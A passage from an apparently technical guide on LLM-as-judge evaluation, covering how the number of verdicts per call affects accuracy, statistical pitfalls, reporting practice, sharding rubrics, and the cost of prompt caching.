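The conditions without the cue should contain a neutral sentence of similar length, since any added text can change some verdicts. Adding an unfavourable cue would make the test stronger. If a judge relies on cues when overloaded, the favourable cue should raise over-acceptance more in large calls than in small ones, and the unfavourable cue should do the same for over-rejection.

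The researcher should also report all four rates, because the size of the interaction depends on whether one measures absolute or relative changes. Suppose a cue raises over-acceptance from 5% to 10% in small calls and from 30% to 42% in large ones. The interaction is 7 percentage points, which suggests that the cue matters more in large calls. In relative terms, however, the cue has a larger effect in small calls, where it doubles the error rate, than in large ones, where it raises the rate by 40%.

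### Duplicate criteria

Near-identical criteria make a dataset look larger than it is. In PaperBench's PINN rubric, 1,963 leaves reduce to 45 distinct templates, and one template accounts for 77% of the leaves. Akinwande and colleagues found that a random draw of 24 leaves contained only about five templates, one of which appeared roughly 18 times.

A judge will tend to get copies of a criterion right or wrong together, so verdicts on 24 copies provide much less evidence than verdicts on 24 different criteria. Copies also make the number of verdicts a poor measure of the judge's workload, because the judge can decide one and repeat its answer for the rest. A call with 24 copies may therefore require little more checking than a call with five.

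Akinwande and colleagues treated leaves as copies if their first 60 characters matched. This check is quick but rough, because it can match leaves that begin alike but have different requirements, and miss leaves that state the same requirement in different words. Duplicates affect PaperBench's own score less, because each branch of the rubric has a fixed weight however many leaves it contains.

### Verdicts from the same task

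Verdicts on different criteria aren't independent evidence if they concern the same document, because a confusing contract, for example, can cause errors on many criteria at once. Treating them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is.

Researchers often calculate confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the result for each. The interval depends on whether they draw single verdicts or whole tasks. On the legal tasks, Sonnet's kappa was 0.039 higher in groups of four than in a full-budget call. The 95% interval for this gain excluded zero when Akinwande and colleagues drew single verdicts (0.009 to 0.069) but included it when they drew whole tasks (−0.033 to 0.111).

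The second interval is 2.4 times as wide. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations, so the verdicts carried only about as much information as one-sixth that number of independent verdicts (1/2.4² ≈ 1/6). Drawing whole tasks is right for a claim about legal work in general, because the next user will bring new contracts. With only 13 tasks, however, even the wider interval is approximate.

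Verdicts from the same call can also be correlated, and an evaluation can account for this by tracking which verdicts shared a prompt when calculating standard errors. This adjustment doesn't always make much difference. When Xie and Alanwar applied it to their estimates of the membership effect, the standard errors changed by factors of only 0.90 to 1.19.

### Labels that length gives away

A judge can score well without checking anything if a surface feature reveals the label. Akinwande and colleagues built one dataset of true and false technical claims about software bugs. In the first version, a classifier that saw only each claim's length separated true from false with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.76. They then made each false claim by slightly changing a true one, keeping the length and structure the same, and the AUC fell to 0.545. The judge's over-acceptance rose from 2.5% to about 9%, which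 suggests that differences in length had been helping it.

If a claim's length hints at its label, this can hide the effect of load. A judge that stops checking some of the claims in a large call can still guess from their length, so its accuracy may barely fall. Training a simple classifier on length alone is a useful check for this before a load sweep. Identifiers can also give labels away, for example if all the true claims come first, so Akinwande and colleagues shuffled the claims before numbering them.

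Rao and Callison-Burch made a similar check with predictors that never read the text being judged. For replies from AI assistants, a constant answer matched the human label 60.0% of the time, while the three LLM judges matched it 39.2% to 54.6% of the time when they judged one criterion per call. For answers to open-ended questions, a predictor that knew only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the label 68.1% of the time, and no judge's accuracy differed significantly from that. Accuracy on either dataset is therefore a weak measure of how carefully a judge reads, and it could stay flat as the number of verdicts per call increases even if the judge reads less carefully.

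### Missing verdicts

Large calls are more likely to lose verdicts, because a long reply may reach the token limit or contain an error that the program can't parse. Suppose a judge should return 100 verdicts but returns 80, of which 72 are correct. Its accuracy is 90% if the researcher drops the missing verdicts and 72% if the researcher counts them as errors. If the program records the missing verdicts as "unmet", they will look like over-rejection.

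A report should give the parse rate, the share of requested verdicts that the program could read, for every group size. The rate can be very low. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters returned only 674 valid verdicts of the 6,000 requested in batches of 25, and Xie and Alanwar left it out of their results. Akinwande and colleagues dropped the smallest token budget, eight tokens per multiplication, from their arithmetic grid because it cut off too many verdicts.

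Retries can recover some of the lost verdicts. Akinwande and colleagues asked the judge to correct its format up to two times and left any verdict that was still absent as missing. *GIM* requires its judge to follow a fixed schema and repeats a failed call up to three times. A schema can make a verdict readable, but the judge may still not have checked the criterion. The number of retries also belongs in the evaluation's report, especially if large calls need more of them.

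### What to report

Akinwande and colleagues recommend reporting decision load alongside token or tool budgets. Xie and Alanwar recommend stating how many batched decisions differ from single-item grading and between two random groupings, next to baselines such as renamed labels. A useful report would cover at least the following:

- How many verdicts each call returned, and whether they concerned several criteria, several items or both.
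- How the researchers formed the groups, and whether the order was fixed, rotated or random.
- The token limit for each call and the number of tokens the judge actually wrote.
- The reasoning setting. Rao and Callison-Burch used the vendors' defaults in their main runs, but OpenRouter, the service through which they reached DeepSeek, didn't document its default. They later repeated the runs at known settings.
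- How often the verdicts agreed with those from single-verdict calls, which way the others changed, and how many changed in a plain rerun.
- The parse rate and the number of retries.

For an invented study of contracts, the report could be as short as this: "Each call returned 16 verdicts on one contract. We drew the groups at random and shuffled the criteria. The judge used medium reasoning and wrote about 3,000 of the 8,000 tokens we allowed. It returned 2,391 of 2,400 verdicts without retries. On a sample of 400 criteria, 9% of verdicts differed from those in single-verdict calls, and two thirds of these changed from unmet to met. In the same sample, 4% of verdicts changed when we sent the same calls again."

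## How many verdicts should one call carry?

One call should carry as many verdicts as the judge can return without losing accuracy, because every additional call resends the evidence. That number differs between judges and tasks, so the best way to find it is a small test on labelled work. If the rubric is too much for one call, it can be split across several, which is called sharding.

### How sharding works

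Akinwande and colleagues set out the procedure as a short algorithm. For a contract and a rubric of 20 criteria, it could work like this:

1. Divide the 20 criteria into groups, for example five groups of four. Each criterion belongs to exactly one group.
2. Send one call per group. Every call contains the whole contract and the same instructions, but only four of the criteria. The calls don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel.
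3. Join the five replies into one list of 20 verdicts and calculate the score as usual.

The last step involves no voting, because each criterion gets only one verdict. The contract stays whole because a criterion may depend on clauses that are far apart.

Each criterion also has to make sense without the others. "Names its source" may be clear in a full rubric, where it follows a criterion about the cost, but if the judge receives it in a separate call, it's unclear what "its" refers to. "Names a source for the cost" is clear on its own.

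### The smallest group isn't always best

Akinwande and colleagues compared three group sizes with Sonnet 4.6 on the *Stay on Topic* submission from PaperBench, which has 116 criteria:

| Criteria per call | Calls | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 0.734 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.860 |
| 116 | 1 | 0.697 |

With balanced labels, these kappas correspond to about 15 wrong verdicts for single-verdict calls, 8 for groups of 32 and 18 for the holistic call. Judging criteria in groups of 32 was therefore more accurate and far cheaper than judging them one at a time.

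Seeing neighbouring criteria together might help a judge. In a PaperBench rubric, neighbours often concern the same experiment, so the judge can find the relevant code once and use it for all of them. The difference in wording between two similar criteria can also show what each one requires. If a submission leaves out a whole experiment, the criteria about it should all fail, so a tendency to give neighbours the same verdict would do little harm in that case.

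A result from the researchers' load sweep also fits this explanation. Sonnet's kappa was only 0.729 when each call contained 32 criteria drawn at random from this rubric, whereas the groups of 32 in the table were probably consecutive blocks, which would keep neighbours together.

But the difference could be noise. The result comes from one submission, and the paper gives no confidence interval for it. Sonnet's holistic call on the same 116 criteria had a kappa of 0.697 in this experiment and 0.553 in the load sweep. The two runs differ by 0.144, more than the 0.126 by which groups of 32 beat single-verdict calls. Opus 4.8 did best on this submission with one criterion per call, so 32 isn't a good size for every judge.

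Small calls can also reduce reliability for other reasons. On lists of eight multiplications, Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 1.00 in a holistic call but only 0.52 when the researchers split the list. On lists of 64, splitting raised kappa from 0.51 to 0.97. The loss on short lists may come from over-reasoning, which the researchers noticed in calls with very few multiplications.

Another option is to show the judge the whole rubric but ask for verdicts on only a few criteria per call, as PaperBench's own judge does with a single criterion. The judge would then see the neighbouring criteria without having to give more verdicts. Akinwande and colleagues didn't compare this with ordinary sharding, so it is unclear whether seeing the neighbouring criteria is enough or the judge has to decide on them together.

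### What each group size costs

For K criteria in groups of g, with evidence of A tokens and c tokens per criterion, the input is approximately:

```
input tokens = ceil(K / g) × A + K × c
```

The term ceil(K / g), which is K / g rounded up, is the number of calls. The evidence goes into every call, while each criterion goes into only one.

The PaperBench run used 1,155,404 tokens with one criterion per call and 50,524 with groups of 32. The first arrangement sends the evidence and instructions 116 times and the second sends them 4 times, so the difference of 1,104,880 tokens is 112 copies. One copy (A) is therefore 9,865 tokens, which leaves 11,064 tokens in each total for the criteria, or about 95 per criterion (c). Any two totals would give some value for A and c, but a whole number for A would be an unlikely coincidence if the formula were wrong.

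Prompt caching reduces the cost of the repeated evidence. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a guide for developers, storing an opening costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reusing it costs 0.1 times the normal price on most of the company's models. OpenAI charges the same ratios on most of its recent models. With caching, the cost in ordinary input tokens is:

```
cost = (1.25 + 0.1 × (calls − 1)) × A + K × c
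```

With four calls, for example, the evidence costs 1.25 + 0.3 = 1.55 times its normal price instead of 4 times. These are the costs for the 116 criteria, in thousands of ordinary input tokens:

| Criteria per call | Calls | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 1,155 | 137 |
| 4 | 29 | 297 | 51 |
| 8 | 15 | 159 | 37 |
| 16 | 8 | 90 | 30 |
| 32 | 4 | 51 | 26 |
| 116 | 1 | 21 | 21 |

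Single-verdict calls cost 23 times as much as groups of 32 without caching, but only about five times as much with it. Cached groups of four cost no more than uncached groups of 32. Some newer models have larger discounts. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and 5% of that for tokens reused from the cache. At those prices, and with the same token counts, the input for all 116 single-verdict calls would cost $4.62 without caching and $0.32 with it.

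The discount depends on how the user sends the calls:

- The evidence must come before the criteria, because the cache only covers text that is identical from the start of the prompt.
- The shared text must be long enough. The minimum is 512 to 4,096 tokens on Anthropic's models, depending on the model, and 1,024 on OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onwards.
- On Anthropic's models, the stored text becomes available only once the first reply has started. If all the calls go out at the same moment, none of them can use it, so it is better to send one call first and the rest after its reply begins.
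- Anthropic keeps the text for five minutes by default and restarts the clock each time a call uses it. OpenAI's default minimum on its recent models is 30 minutes.

A user who can wait for the results can save more. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount on input and output for calls sent through its Batch API, and this discount can be combined with caching. The Batch API processes the calls later but keeps them separate, so it doesn't make verdicts influence each other.

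The judge's output also narrows the cost gap between group sizes. On Opus 5.5, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. If the judge writes 100 tokens per criterion, its output on 116 criteria costs as much as 58,000 input tokens. With this added to the cached figures, single-verdict calls cost only 2.3 times as much as groups of 32. The ratio would be higher if the judge wrote more about each criterion in small calls than in large ones.

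### Getting more out of a single call

A user can also try to make the judge check each criterion properly without adding calls. Akinwande and colleagues tested a table in which the judge writes one row per criterion, with the criterion's identifier, a supporting quotation from the work and a verdict. The quotation is meant to force the judge to look at the evidence each time. These are the kappas for Opus 4.8 on *Stay on Topic*:

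| Criteria in the set | Holistic | One call with a table | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.690 |
| 32 | 0.638 | 0.729 | 0.785 |
| 64 | 0.618 | 0.651 | 0.779 |
| 116 | 0.619 | 0.570 | 0.743 |

At 16 criteria, the table does about as well as sharding. At 116, it falls 0.173 behind and is less accurate than even an ordinary holistic call. The program could read every reply, so missing verdicts don't explain the decline. But the table had the same limit of 8,000 output tokens as the full-budget call, so the judge had less room for each quotation on the longest list.

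Sonnet's results don't follow the same pattern, although the researchers say they do. Compared with a holistic call, the table lowered Sonnet's kappa by 0.081 with 16 criteria and 0.057 with 32, but raised it by 0.103 with 64 and 0.108 with 116. Sharding beat the table from 32 criteria onwards, but its lead was largest at 32, whereas with Opus the lead grew steadily.

The table worked best on the legal tasks. Sonnet had a kappa of 0.614 with a table and 0.611 with groups of four, compared with 0.531 in an ordinary holistic call. With a simpler instruction to cite evidence for each criterion, its kappa was 0.568. For a long contract with a short rubric, a table may therefore be the cheapest way to get accurate verdicts, because it needs only one copy of the contract. This advantage disappears with long rubrics. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, a table of 8,000 tokens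 costs as much as 40,000 input tokens, and at that length cached groups of four are about as cheap.

Telling the judge to work step by step is even easier to try, since it adds only a sentence or two to the prompt. This instruction solved the problem on the arithmetic lists but did not help when Opus judged all 116 PaperBench criteria. It can also do slight harm. When Sonnet checked ten factual claims, the full-budget call had a kappa of 0.662 with the instruction, compared with 0.688 for the ordinary call.

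### Extra calls for each group

Once the criteria are in small groups, a user could spend more on each group, for example by having several calls judge it and combining their verdicts. Akinwande and colleagues tested several such additions with Sonnet on *Stay on Topic*, always starting from groups of four:

| Method | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Groups of four, one call each | 0.738 |
| Same prompt several times, majority decides | 0.750 |
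| Differently worded prompts, majority decides | 0.747 |
| Two opposed calls, a further call settles disputes | 0.779 |
| A call argues against each criterion before the verdict | 0.601 |
| Each criterion split into two to four smaller checks | 0.857 |

Repeating the prompt or varying its wording barely helps, probably because the judge makes many of the same mistakes each time. Using an extra call to settle disagreements helps a little more, with a gain of 0.040 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.072). In this method, the judge looks for support for each criterion in one call and requires firm evidence in another. If the verdicts differ, the judge reads both arguments in a third call and decides. The method therefore takes at least two calls per group instead of one.

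This gain also doesn't hold for every judge and task. The same method raised Opus's kappa on the submission by only 0.012 and lowered Haiku's by 0.092. It slightly lowered kappa for both Sonnet and Opus on the legal tasks and made almost no difference on the clinical trials.

Having a call argue against every criterion lowered kappa by 0.137. This may have made the final judge too strict, because it read only the case against each criterion.

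Splitting each criterion into smaller checks produced the largest gain in the table, but on the same submission it changed Opus's kappa by only 0.001. It reduced accuracy in seven of eleven combinations of judge and dataset. On the legal tasks it lowered kappa by 0.097 for Sonnet and 0.152 for Opus, and on the clinical trials by 0.103 for Haiku and 0.174 for Sonnet.

One reason may be that the final call combines the answers to the smaller checks without rereading the work. It can't detect when the checks leave out part of the original criterion. On the clinical trials, the method also made judges answer "no information" less often, although the experts often considered that answer correct. Haiku's share of such answers fell from 29% to 18%. Splitting a criterion makes most sense when it already consists of separate facts, such as "states the price, the delivery date and the penalty for delay".

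Even in the best case, the smaller checks did no better than the plain groups of 32 did in the other run (0.857 and 0.860), and they needed many more calls. Finding a good group size is therefore worth trying before paying for more calls.

### Separate items

When the items are separate, such as students' answers, Xie and Alanwar recommend judging each ambiguous one in its own call. Batching may be acceptable for easy items, but they advise measuring its effect first. Voting over several orders of a batch isn't a good substitute for judging items alone, because even nine orders leave more than half of the flipped verdicts uncorrected.

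Batching everything and then rejudging only the items the judge is unsure about would miss many of the decisions that depend on the batch. On harm and short answers, moving an item to a different batch changed 14 to 38% of the decisions the judge was unsure about when it saw the item alone, but also 6 to 21% of those it was sure about. It is safer to choose by task. Decisions about harmful comments justify separate calls, but star ratings may not, because a new batch rarely changed them.

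Judging items alone costs less than it might seem, because the calls repeat only the instructions. Xie and Alanwar give the input cost per item as follows, where S is the length of the shared instructions, L the length of an item, k the batch size and r the price of cached text relative to normal input:

```
alone, with caching:       r × S + L
in a batch, no caching:    S / k + L
```

Suppose the instructions take up 2,000 tokens and each comment 100. Judging a comment alone costs 2,100 tokens without caching and 0.1 × 2,000 + 100 = 300 with it. In a batch of 25, the cost is 2,000 / 25 + 100 = 180 tokens, or 108 if the batch uses the cache as well. Separate calls are then about 1.7 to 2.8 times as expensive as batches, instead of 12 to 19 times. (The formula leaves out the one-time cost of storing the instructions and the cost of the output.)

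Short instructions may fall below the minimum length for caching, but lengthening them to reach it can save money. OpenAI calculates that over ten calls, expanding a shared opening of at least 221 tokens to the 1,024-token minimum costs less than leaving it uncached. The added text could be worked examples, but these can change the verdicts, so they need testing too.

People who run their own models can also restrict the attention mechanism so that each verdict depends only on the shared instructions and the item being judged. Several items can then share a prompt without influencing each other, as long as an item's label and position don't affect its verdict either.

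### Choosing a group size with a pilot

A pilot is a load sweep on a sample of labelled work, with the aim of choosing a group size for the rest. It could proceed as follows:

1. Collect work that resembles what the judge will grade later, including some of the longest documents, and have experts label it. Set aside about a third of it for the final check.
2. Decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for a lower cost, for example two percentage points. Setting this limit before seeing the results prevents the cost from influencing it.
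3. Run the judge with one criterion per call, with the whole rubric in one call, and with two or three sizes in between. If the rubric is short, add a single call with a table.
4. For each size, calculate the accuracy, both error rates and the actual cost. Exclude any size that raises a serious kind of error too much, even if its overall accuracy is good.
5. Compare every remaining size with the most accurate one on the same criteria. Choose the cheapest size whose loss is within the limit even at the unfavourable end of its 95% interval.
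6. Test that size on the work set aside.

These invented results are for contracts of 34,000 tokens with 32 criteria each. The costs assume caching at the standard ratios and 95 tokens per criterion, and are in thousands of ordinary input tokens per contract:

| Criteria per call | Accuracy | Difference from best (95% interval) | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | −0.3 (−1.3 to 0.7) | 151 |
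| 4 | 88.4% | – | 69 |
| 8 | 87.6% | −0.8 (−1.9 to 0.3) | 56 |
| 16 | 85.0% | −3.4 (−4.9 to −1.9) | 49 |
| 32 | 82.1% | −6.3 (−8.1 to −4.5) | 37 |

If accuracy can drop by at most two points, eight criteria per call is the best choice. Groups of four have the highest measured accuracy, but they use 24% more tokens, and the data don't show that they are more accurate than groups of eight. Groups of 16 would save another 7,000 tokens but could lower accuracy by almost five points.

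The final check matters because the most accurate of several sizes often owes part of its score to luck. The result for groups of 32 on *Stay on Topic*, for example, needs such a check before anyone relies on it. A new judge, a much longer rubric or a different kind of document can change the best size, so each calls for a new pilot.

When a pilot isn't possible, four to eight criteria per call is a cautious starting point for long documents. On the legal tasks, neither Opus nor Sonnet was clearly less accurate with eight criteria per call than with four. In the PaperBench example, groups of this size with caching cost only about two to two and a half times as much as a holistic call.

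A holistic call suffices if its loss in the pilot is within the limit, which is most likely for short texts with short rubrics. A user without labels can sometimes use a flip test to show that the loss is within the limit. If the flip rate between the holistic call and single-verdict calls is below the limit on a large sample, splitting the rubric isn't worth the extra calls.
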